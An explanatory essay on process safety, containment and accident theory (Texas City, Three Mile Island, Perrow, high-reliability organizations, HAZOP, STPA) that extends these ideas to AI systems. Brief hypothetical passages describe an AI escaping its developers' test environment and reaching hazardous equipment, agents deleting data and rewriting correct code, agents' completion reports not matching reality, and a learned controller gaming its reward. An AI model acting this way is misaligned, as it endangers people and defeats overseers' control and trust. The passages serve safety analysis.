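# Process safety and containment in hazardous systems that operators do not fully understand

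## What process safety and containment are, and what operators may not know

Process safety is the branch of engineering and management that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials, such as refineries and chemical works. The term came into wide use after the 1984 toxic release at Bhopal, India, according to the National Research Council's *Bhopal and Chemical Process Safety* (2012).

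The central aim of process safety is containment. A hazardous plant holds energy and toxic material inside steel equipment, and the people around it are safe as long as both stay there. Loss of containment is the unplanned escape of hazardous material or energy from the equipment meant to hold it. Engineers guard against it with barriers, which are equipment or actions that stop a hazardous sequence or limit its harm. The people who choose the barriers and run the plant cannot see inside most of it, so they rely on gauges, drawings and experience, any of which can be wrong.

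### Why a good injury record says little about explosions

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which the oil company BP set up after an explosion at its Texas City refinery, distinguished process safety from personal safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which ordinarily hurt one person, while process safety covers releases of dangerous material or energy, which can kill many people at once, including the plant's neighbors.

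Texas City is the usual example of what happens when a company confuses personal safety with process safety. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery there killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had a very low personal injury rate, but 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, calls the injury rate a misleading indicator of process safety. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch honoring their injury record when the unit exploded, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*, and officials were praising a low injury rate on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig the day it blew up.

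Part of the explanation is that the causes differ. Handrails, gloves and driving rules prevent injuries, but they do not repair a corroded pipe or a failed alarm.

In Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, an industry representative cites a rate of 1.1 injuries per 100 full-time workers at US refineries in 2008, against 5 in manufacturing as a whole. At that rate, a site with 1,000 workers has about 11 injuries a year, enough for a manager to see whether the injury rate is improving. Suppose the same site also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a major explosion, an appallingly high risk. It would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). A site a hundred times safer would have about a 99.9% chance, so ten years without an explosion is little evidence of which kind of site a manager is running.

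The way companies calculate the injury rate makes it even less useful. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, leaves deaths out of its recordable injury rate. BP included them but counted a death the same as an injury.

These cases show that a plant can have a low injury rate while its process safety program is "in shambles", as Bill Hoyle, a retired CSB investigations manager, described Texas City to Safety+Health. They cannot show that a low injury rate is a bad sign, because investigators chose them after something had exploded and nobody in these accounts compares injury rates with explosions across many plants. The industry seems to have accepted that a low injury rate can coexist with poor process safety. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, refiners have had a separate standard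 for process safety indicators since 2010, with two tiers suited to national public reporting and two for use inside a single site.

### One reactor, from the inside out

A stirred steel vessel may hold two liquids that react and give off heat, with cooling water running through a jacket around the vessel. If the reaction produces heat faster than the water removes it, the temperature rises, and the reaction speeds up and produces still more heat. Engineers call this a runaway. Several layers of protection separate a runaway from the people outside.

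The vessel and its pipes are the first layer of containment. As long as the metal is sound, they hold the contents without anyone's attention, up to the pressure and temperature that the designers chose.

The basic process control system keeps the reaction inside those limits in normal operation. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with the target and adjusts a valve to let in more or less cooling water. Similar loops control pressure, level and flow. On most days the plant needs no other protection.

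When a reading drifts too far, an alarm sounds and the operator has to work out why. A pump may have stopped, or the sensor may be faulty. In batch reactors, alarms alert the operator once temperature, pressure or level passes a preset limit, and the reaction must stop if the process then passes its safe limits (Margetts, 1987).

The safety instrumented system is there to stop it, using its own sensors, logic and valves. On our reactor it might shut off the feed and open the cooling water fully. The right action depends on when the failure happens. Margetts points out that if it happens while operators are filling or emptying the vessel, it is enough to abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe positions. During the reaction that may not be enough, because the material already in the vessel keeps producing heat.

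Separate sensors for a controller and its alarm help prevent one fault from disabling both. If they share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading, the controller cuts the cooling and the alarm stays silent. Engineers call this loss of two barriers to one fault a common-cause failure. To avoid such failures, *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends different technologies, independent power and other utilities, and physical separation. It measures the reliability of a rarely used protective system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when needed.

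If pressure rises anyway, a relief valve opens. The simplest kind has a disc that a spring holds shut until the pressure beneath it overcomes the spring, so it needs no software or electricity. The valve keeps the vessel from bursting by letting some of the contents out, so the contents need somewhere safe to go.

Scrubbers and flares treat escaping vapor. A scrubber washes the vapor with a liquid that neutralizes the poison in it. A flare burns flammable vapor. Because a flare handles gas, a drum upstream catches any liquid first and must be big enough to hold it.

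Emergency response is the outermost layer of protection. Firefighters and medical teams go in, neighbors stay indoors with the windows shut, and everyone without a reason to be near the unit should already be away from it. These measures reduce the number of people the release can reach, but they don't prevent it.

At Texas City these layers failed roughly in order. The CSB found that operators restarting a distillation tower pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours with the outlet valve closed, contrary to the startup procedure. The level indicator showed the level falling even as the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and the tower had no automatic device to stop the filling. Liquid ran over the top and down a pipe to the three relief valves, where the pressure rose from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened as designed and for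 six minutes sent liquid to a drum that was too small for it. The drum's 113-foot stack was open to the air and had never had a flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were in or near office trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

So a layer can work and people can still die, if it passes the hazard on to a layer that cannot cope.

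### The management of process safety

Valves stick, alarms fail and procedures go out of date, so managers have to keep the layers in the condition their designers assumed. In the United States, OSHA's standard 1910.119 sets out what this involves. Congress listed fourteen minimum requirements in 1990, and OSHA issued the final standard in 1992. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), applies once a site holds more than a threshold amount of a listed substance. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine, 100 pounds for phosgene and 10,000 pounds for most flammable gases and liquids.

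OSHA's own fourteen elements come in no particular grouping, but they sort fairly well by purpose.

| Purpose | Elements | Some of what the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Know the hazards | Process safety information; process hazard analysis; employee participation; trade secrets | Compile data on the chemicals, technology and equipment; have a team study the hazards and revisit the study at least every five years; consult workers; share even confidential data with those who need it |
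| Run the plant within its limits | Operating procedures; training; contractors | Write steps for each phase, including startup and emergency shutdown; repeat training at least every three years; tell contractors about the hazards |
| Keep equipment sound | Mechanical integrity; hot work permits | Inspect and test vessels, pipes, relief devices, shutdown systems, controls and pumps; authorize welding and other spark-producing work |
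| Control change | Management of change; pre-startup safety review | Review a change before making it; check equipment, procedures and training before hazardous chemicals go in |
| Prepare and learn | Emergency planning and response; incident investigation; compliance audits | Keep an emergency plan; start investigating within 48 hours; audit at least every three years |

These are mostly duties to carry out and record activities. They do not set a maximum acceptable chance of an explosion, and a company can keep the required records without operating safely. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA found 301 egregious willful violations at the refinery. OSHA inspectors had visited several times in the preceding years but had not identified the likelihood of a catastrophe. The CSB describes a "check the box" mentality at the refinery, with staff signing off on requirements that nobody had met.

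The European counterpart is the Seveso rules, named after the Italian town where a chemical accident in 1976 prompted the first directive, according to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards*. The current version, often called Seveso III, is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012).

### What operators may not know

OSHA's standard requires employers to compile written information before they start the hazard analysis, but they can only record what someone knows.

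Sometimes nobody knows the physics or the chemistry. A mixture that is stable at its working temperature might begin a second, much hotter reaction forty degrees above it, and no chemist has ever heated a sample that far. The standard calls for data on reactivity, thermal stability and the effects of accidentally mixing materials, but it includes only mixing that "could foreseeably occur", which leaves out a reaction that no one suspects.

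In other cases people understand each part but miss how the parts can affect one another. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, in 2023, metal debris from portable work lights, left inside a drum after maintenance, punctured a rupture disc (a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure). Ethylene oxide then entered relief piping that contained air, and ignited. The flame traveled into the drum, which failed and released more than 31,000 pounds of the chemical, according to a report on the CSB's findings in the trade publication Chemical Processing. Someone designing a relief system could easily overlook work lights. In a passage from her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in the essay *System safety*, the engineer Nancy Leveson describes the operation of some systems as "so complex that it defies the understanding of all but a few experts", and adds that even the experts sometimes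 have incomplete information. Part of her point is that subsystems can each work correctly and still combine to cause a disaster, so checking them one at a time will not reveal the danger.

The plant may also be in a state that its instruments do not show. At 1:04 p.m. on the day of the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower stood at 158 feet, but the control system indicated 7.9 feet. An overfilled tower is an ordinary problem, but the operators did not know they had one.

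The right remedy depends on what operators don't know. For example, a better level gauge would not have revealed an untested reaction, and laboratory chemistry would not have found the debris at Plaquemine.

Ignorance can be overemphasized, though. Trevor Kletz, a process safety expert whom the CSB quotes, held that industrial accidents occur "because we do not use available knowledge". The Texas City accident supports his view, since BP's files already contained much of the information the operators lacked that afternoon. BP started the unit despite earlier reports that the level indicator was malfunctioning. Most previous startups had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and flammable material had escaped from the stack in eight serious releases. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated.

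Learned AI systems add a further gap, because their makers cannot derive a system's behavior from its design. An engineer with the drawings of a relief valve can work out the pressure at which it will open. A programmer can read a conventional shutdown program line by line and trace what it will do with a given input, though this gets hard with large programs. The makers of a learned system choose its structure, training data and training procedure, but training then sets the very large number of internal values that produce its behavior. The makers find out how the system behaves by testing it, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. They can also inspect every internal value whenever they like, which gives them a more complete set of readings than any refinery operator has had, but they still cannot predict from those values what the system will do next.

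### Two routes from automated systems to mass casualties

One way AI could cause an accident is by controlling hazardous equipment. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or equipment. In a plant, it might set temperatures and open valves, which the basic process control system and the operator do now. Whether its mistakes kill anyone then depends heavily on the outer layers of protection. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of the agent's commands. But a safety instrumented system is no longer an independent barrier if the agent can change its settings.

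The other route starts with an AI that nobody meant to put in charge of anything dangerous. It escapes its developers' test environment, or someone misuses it. It then either reaches hazardous equipment over a network or supplies dangerous knowledge, such as how to make and spread a toxic agent. Containment here means keeping the AI within the computers, permissions and outside contacts its developers intended. If the target is equipment, the plant's own valves and trips may still stop the sequence. Knowledge is harder to control once it gets out, because people can copy it and no equivalent of a scrubber or flare can neutralize it as it spreads.

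## Judging whether a system can be operated safely: the theories of accidents

Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether good management can keep a plant safe when its operators do not fully understand it. Some hold that certain plants will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Others point to organizations that do dangerous work every day and rarely have a serious accident. The argument grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

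### Three Mile Island

The station's second reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Pumps sent that water through two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to make steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, kept the pressure up. Operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the reactor's core, so they estimated this from the water level in the pressurizer.

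The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported that the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28. It thought the probable cause was water leaking into the air system that worked some valves, a fault that had already occurred at least twice.

The reactor water had too little to carry its heat away, so it grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and shut down the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material decaying in the fuel still heated the water, at first giving off about 6% as much heat as the reaction had.

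The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel indicated that the power opening the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not the valve's position.

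Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure started two emergency pumps, which together injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the pumps would have kept the core covered. But the level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely with water, because they would then struggle to control the pressure and might damage the equipment. A few minutes later, one operator switched off one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

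By then the reactor water was close to boiling. Between five and six minutes into the accident, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators responded by draining more water.

There were other signs of a leak, but the crew had to pick them out from more than 100 alarms. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F, and one emergency procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200 °F before the accident. He attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Two closed valves had also cut off the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights. Someone found the closed valves after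 eight minutes, and the President's Commission judged that they made no significant difference except to add to the confusion.

Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators followed their training again and shut the pumps down to protect them, the last two at 5:41. By about 6:00 some of the metal tubes holding the fuel had ruptured. The plant was badly damaged, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, but most of the radiation stayed inside. The President's Commission expected fewer than ten extra cancer deaths, and quite possibly none.

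The operators do not seem to have been careless. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. The panel showed temperature and pressure but did not directly indicate that the two together meant boiling, and nobody had specifically trained the operators on the dangers of boiling in the core. Cutting back the emergency water must have looked like the cautious choice. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had seen operators make the same mistake in an earlier accident. He asked for clear instructions 13 months before Three Mile Island, but none followed.

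The industry and its regulator had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, where equipment must respond before people can. They gave less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and require operators to use judgment. Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on. But it concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable" given the training, the procedures and the control room.

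### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that some systems will have accidents of this kind even with better training and better control rooms. By "normal" he meant unavoidable in the long run, not frequent. His theory is based on two properties of a system.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor readily see. At Three Mile Island, boiling in the reactor raised the water level in a different tank, which made a shortage of water look like a surplus. According to *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, automatic controls can add to the difficulty because they compensate for a fault and so hide it. They can also create faults. *Understanding and Avoiding AI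 Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted their own settings as they ran. After running steadily for a long time, some would suddenly begin to oscillate, because steady running had given them too little information to keep their settings accurate.

Tight coupling is the lack of time, slack or substitutes that would let people interrupt a disturbance before it spreads. A factory with a week's stock of parts can keep running when a delivery is late, while one that receives parts just in time may have to stop.

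Each property calls for a different kind of organization. When surprises are common, operators need freedom to investigate and act, because nobody can write the procedure in advance. When trouble spreads fast, someone has to coordinate the response and everyone else has to follow a drill. Perrow thought no organization could do both at once, so he concluded that no form of control was adequate for a system with both properties.

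| | Interactions mostly predictable | Interactions often unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Central control works (a railway) | Needs central and local control together (a large nuclear plant) |
| Loose coupling | Either works (an assembly line) | Local control works (a university) |

The obvious remedy is redundancy, meaning a spare part or person that can do the same job if the first one fails. Perrow distrusted it because every spare adds connections and people who trust the spare take more risks. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that designers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use this example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, though they otherwise disagree with much of Perrow's argument. They add the space shuttle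 Challenger, which NASA launched in cold weather partly because managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. When the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

Perrow advised simplifying a complex system and loosening a tightly coupled one. If neither is possible, and the system could cause a catastrophe, he thought society should give it up. He put large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons in that category.

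It is hard to know which cell of the table a system belongs in. The people planning a well operation on Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, did not think it particularly complex or dangerous. Then the crew lost control of the well, and gas came up through the sea around the platform. They needed drilling mud to stop the flow, but a supply vessel might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud they had, but it was off because it too might have ignited the gas. The crew did regain control. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling can change quickly, which makes Perrow's classification less useful as a forecast.

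### Organizations that rarely have accidents

Perrow's book prompted researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick to look for organizations that ought to fail often and don't. They studied air traffic control, the management of electricity grids and two US aircraft carriers, whose crews they watched at work in peacetime. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini reported that a carrier typically handles over 10,000 landings in a six-month deployment without an accident. Crews move aircraft around the deck more than 600 times a day, and two aircraft touch about once in 7,000 moves, or roughly once every twelve days.

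The researchers credited several practices. Crew members knew one another's jobs and could see one another working, so they caught mistakes early. At least three people shared control of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. People reported their own errors, and when the work became frantic, authority passed from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem. In air traffic control, a colleague would sit beside a controller who had a heavy load and help watch for problems.

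Weick used these observations to answer Perrow's point about central and local control. He argued that people who share training, stories and priorities will make compatible decisions without waiting for orders, so culture partly replaces central control.

It is a good answer to the claim that no organization can combine the two, since aircraft carriers seem to do so. It is a weaker answer for Three Mile Island, where the operators also shared their training, but that training was wrong.

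### Were the safe organizations really the difficult ones?

Dulac and colleagues, all engineers, think the high reliability researchers studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept its parts from interfering with one another. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited how aircraft pass between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. Two of the high reliability researchers, La Porte and Consolini, wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

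The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup. At any time, NASA was flying with over 3,000 waivers for problems it had not fully resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank at launch, but they still did not fully understand why. NASA also had schedules and budgets to meet, whereas a peacetime aircraft carrier could usually put safety first without giving up much.

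The same critics question whether the chosen organizations were especially safe. An organization passed Roberts's test if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous plant can pass if every second counts as an opportunity to fail. Accident rates for the same activity over the same period would be a better measure, and by that measure carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

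A defender of the studies might reply that air traffic control is loosely coupled because people keep it that way. They decide each day how many aircraft to let in and how far apart to hold them, and an organization with worse habits might let the gaps shrink. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports only the narrower lesson that good habits preserve the slack the design made available.

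Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow on different grounds. They say he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, and so concludes too quickly that every safety measure adds complexity. Replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, for example, makes a plant simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm, since lifeboats are useful no matter why a ship sinks. The criticism is a little unfair, because Perrow's theory itself recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. They still disagree about how far redesign can go. No designer can switch off the heat of radioactive decay, for example, but a different reactor design might give operators more time before the water runs low.

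Another way to reconcile the theories is to consider how an organization changes over time. Williams and Yampolskiy summarize an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an organization can start out with good habits and gradually lose them, as people find quicker ways of working and stop following the written procedures. This causes no accident while conditions are easy, but when an emergency demands close coordination, people can no longer provide it. On this account, high reliability theory describes the early period and Perrow's theory describes the later failure. The account is plausible, but it also lets either theory explain almost any history in hindsight.

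### What the tests found

That flexibility makes the theories hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without accidents cannot rule out a future one, so it cannot disprove the claim that an accident will happen eventually. But the claim that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than other plants is testable, provided someone can measure complexity and coupling.

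In a 1993 study, Scott Sagan examined US nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He chose them as a hard case for Perrow's theory because their public safety record was excellent. He found several serious incidents of the kinds the theory predicts. Strict discipline sometimes encouraged secrecy and cover-ups, and lower-level decisions repeatedly favored military readiness over safety. But no accidental nuclear war followed, so a supporter of high reliability theory can say that the precautions worked. Sagan's evidence shows that these problems occur even in disciplined organizations, but it can't show how likely they were to end in disaster.

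Statistical tests are scarcer. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports that researchers had carried out very few tests since Perrow's book appeared. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined whether the resources available to 70 US refineries were related to how often they accidentally released hazardous substances from 1993 to 1997. The relationship was statistically significant (p = .01), meaning that if no relationship existed, one at least that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself.

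This is useful because a manager can change a budget more easily than the chemistry. But "validated" is too strong, because the result concerns resources, which are at most one influence on coupling, and a correlation cannot establish that resources caused the difference. Accidental releases are a better guide to explosions than slips and falls are, since releases and explosions both involve loss of containment, but most releases are not catastrophes.

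Complexity is also hard to separate from age. Andrew Hopkins, quoted in Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure*, cites a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. Their owners had added and linked processes for longer than anyone could remember. If such refineries have more releases, the cause might be worn equipment rather than complexity. According to SINTEF, Hopkins has also argued that most major accidents result from problems other than the mismatch Perrow described.

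So the tests give some support to the idea that slack matters, but they do not show that any particular plant is bound to have an accident, or that good habits alone can prevent one.

### Holes in barriers, or failures of control

Neither theory explains in much detail how a particular accident unfolds. The best-known picture of that comes from the psychologist James Reason, who drew successive barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes where each barrier is weak. Some holes are mistakes people make on the day, and others are conditions that have existed for years, such as a poor design or missed maintenance. An accident happens when the holes line up. In some versions, the holes also move and change size.

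The picture is easy to grasp and encourages managers to look for weaknesses in every layer. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that it only redraws the old chain of events, in which one failure leads to the next, and that it puts too much emphasis on workers' errors. The second objection seems overstated, since Reason's long-standing conditions direct attention to managers and designers. The first is more serious, because some accidents have no failed part to put in the chain.

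The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software each did what their designers had specified. When the legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Dulac and colleagues use the case to distinguish reliability, which is whether each part meets its specification, from safety, which depends on how the parts work together.

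Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events. Engineers identify the limits the system must stay within, such as the minimum water level that keeps a reactor's core covered. The person or machine enforcing each limit needs a way to act, feedback about the result and an accurate picture of the system's current state. An accident can follow if any of these is missing or wrong. The same analysis applies to companies and governments. When Ontario closed a government water-testing laboratory, the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministries. Officials lost their feedback on water quality, and in the town of Walkerton 2,400 people fell ill and seven died.

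Three Mile Island shows why the difference matters. An investigator looking for holes would list a stuck valve, a poor indicator and emergency pumps that someone turned down, and might recommend another barrier. But the operators already had a second valve that could have stopped the leak, and pumps that could have replaced the water. They didn't use them properly because they believed the reactor had too much water. An investigator using Leveson's approach would examine that belief and the instruments that produced it.

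Almost any accident looks like inadequate control once investigators know what happened, so this theory is as hard to disprove as Perrow's. Dulac and colleagues argue that it is practical by listing places where people have applied it, including the shuttle program and a hospital, but this doesn't show that it reduced accidents there. The theory has also led to a method of hazard analysis, which researchers can at least compare with other methods by how many hazards each finds.

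### Questions for a manager

A manager can decide whether to run a plant without settling this dispute. The theories suggest four practical questions, and the answers differ a good deal between a batch reactor, an air traffic control center and a group of AI agents working on shared servers.

| | Batch reactor | Air traffic control | AI agents on shared servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people stop it safely? | Only partly, because material already in the vessel keeps reacting | Not at once, because aircraft in the air still have to land | Often, but a sudden stop can leave a task half done |
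| How much time is there? | It depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel | As much as the spacing between aircraft allows | Possibly seconds, unless the owners build in delays |
| What is shared? | Cooling water, power, perhaps sensors | Radio, radar, runways | Files, passwords, often the same underlying model |
| What do people measure only indirectly? | The speed of the reaction, which they infer from temperature | Altitude, which each aircraft's own equipment reports | Whether the work is correct, which they infer from logs, tests and the agents' reports |

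A system's complexity and coupling can change. A chemical engineer can loosen the coupling by adding one ingredient slowly, so that little unreacted material builds up in the vessel and shutting off the feed takes effect quickly. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife airport in poor visibility. The airport was extremely crowded and had to handle very large aircraft on a narrow runway. Weick argued that these conditions, together with errors in radio communication, made air traffic control, ordinarily a manageable system, complex and tightly coupled.

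AI agents can end up in Perrow's worst category without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company has forty agents maintaining its software, all with access to the same files. One deletes data it thinks is out of date. Others find their tests failing and start rewriting code that was correct, and each change causes more tests to fail. Each step could look harmless, and the sequence could be over before a person reads the first log. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expect directly interacting algorithms to form tightly coupled systems, and they consider a normal accident only a matter of time. Their forecast has the same weakness as Perrow's, since no period without accidents could refute it. But the company can reduce the coupling, for example by giving each agent its own copy of the files and delaying deletions for a day.

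The owners can also borrow the carrier's rule that anyone may call off a landing. It lets local people stop an action but not start one, which avoids much of the conflict with central control. SINTEF notes that spreading veto powers in this way suits situations where doing nothing is safer than acting. Pausing an agent is safer when it is about to send a payment, but may not be when it is halfway through moving a database. At Three Mile Island, turning down the pumps was dangerous. The owners therefore need to work out in advance which tasks an agent can safely abandon at any point.

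Indirect measurement may be the hardest problem of the four. An agent's report that it has finished a task is like the valve light because it shows what the agent output, not necessarily the state of the files. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI system that gives a misleading explanation of a fault is harder to repair than one that reports only that something is wrong. Asking a second agent to check the first helps only if the two are likely to make different mistakes. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami, all three engines lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one. Two agents built on the same model could similarly miss the same errors.

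## Finding hazards before they cause harm

People who simply list what could go wrong in a plant tend to list what has gone wrong before, so safety engineers use methods that make them consider less familiar possibilities. Chemical companies commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines the equipment piece by piece. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control, analysts examine the decisions and commands instead.

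### A hazard and operability study

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP, which dates from the 1960s, as structured, team-based brainstorming. An engineer, an operator, an instrument specialist and a few others review drawings of the plant together, and a leader keeps them to the procedure.

The team divides the plant into small parts, such as one pipe or one vessel, and writes down each part's design intent, which is what it should do in normal operation. They then combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. Each combination that makes sense describes a departure from the intent. The team would discuss "no flow" in a cooling pipe but skip "reverse temperature", which has no meaning. For each departure, they look for causes, work out the consequences, list existing safeguards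 and decide whether to add anything.

In the cooled reactor described earlier, two liquids react and give off heat. Suppose operators fill it with liquid A and then pump in liquid B over four hours, while cooling water holds the mixture at 80 °C. Two rows of the study might look like this.

| Part and design intent | Departure | Possible causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
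| Cooling pipe: carry enough water to hold the vessel at 80 °C | No flow | The pump stops; the control valve sticks shut; someone leaves a hand valve closed after maintenance | The temperature rises and the reaction may run away | High-temperature alarm; automatic trip that stops the feed; relief valve | Check that the alarm and the trip do not share the controller's thermometer |
| Feed pipe: carry liquid B from its tank to the vessel | Reverse flow | The feed pump stops while the pressure is higher in the vessel than in the tank | Liquid A enters the tank and reacts with B there, where there is no cooling | One-way valve in the pipe | Add a valve that closes when the pump stops |

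Without prompting, most engineers would think of losing the cooling water, but fewer would think of the feed running backwards into a storage tank. The word "reverse" makes the team consider that possibility.

The method is thorough about whatever appears on the drawings but less reliable for things that do not, such as the debris from work lights that caused the Plaquemine explosion. It also depends on the team's knowledge of the consequences, such as how violent a reaction will be, because the guide words do not supply it.

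### STPA and a learned controller

Now suppose the company gives control of the cooling valve to a learned controller trained on records of past batches. A HAZOP team would probably add "controller fault" to the causes of "no flow". But a learned controller can also set the valve to a dangerous position without any fault, by doing what its training led it to do.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps. Analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the people affected will not accept, and hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. In our example, the loss is someone's death, and one hazard is a vessel that holds more unreacted B than the cooling could handle if all of it reacted at once. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that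 the vessel must never hold that much unreacted B.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Operators choose the recipe and start the feed. The learned controller moves the cooling valve, and a thermometer sends back the temperature. Engineers belong in the drawing too, because they decide when to retrain the controller.

The analysts then check whether each command could be unsafe in any of the four ways listed in the method. In this example, the command is "open the cooling valve wider".

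| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The valve stays where it is while the reaction speeds up |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The valve opens wide early in the batch, and the vessel becomes so cold that the reaction nearly stops |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The valve opens only after the reaction is producing heat faster than full cooling can remove it |
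| The controller gives it for the wrong length of time | The valve closes again as soon as the temperature dips, with much of the B still unreacted |

The last step is to work out why each of these could happen. Overcooling, for example, could happen if the engineers rewarded the controller for never exceeding 80 °C and it learned to cool hard at the start. If the vessel sits at 60 °C for two hours while the feed continues, up to half of the batch's B may build up unreacted. When the mixture warms up, that B can react all at once. The thermometer, valve and controller have all worked, and the high-temperature alarm has not sounded because the vessel was cold.

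Neither of the two HAZOP rows contains this scenario. A full study would include "more flow" in the cooling pipe, and a good chemist on the team might well see the danger, but the team would be less likely to ask what the engineers had rewarded the controller for.

STPA also directs attention to what the operators believe. Suppose scale slowly builds up inside the cooling jacket. The controller compensates by opening the valve further each week, so the operators still see a steady 80 °C. They don't learn that the spare cooling capacity is nearly gone until a warm day uses up the rest. An analyst who checks what information each person needs would notice that nobody is watching the valve position.

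The company could respond to the overcooling scenario with a separate device that stops the feed whenever the vessel's temperature falls below, say, 70 °C. The device would work just as well if the cause turned out to be a faulty valve.

### Does STPA find more hazards than HAZOP?

Advocates of STPA usually favor it for the kinds of causes it covers. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* reports that many believe STPA finds all the causes that older reliability methods find, as well as others, such as unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes STPA as a replacement for methods such as HAZOP in complex systems, but also cites researchers who chose to adapt HAZOP to systems that learn.

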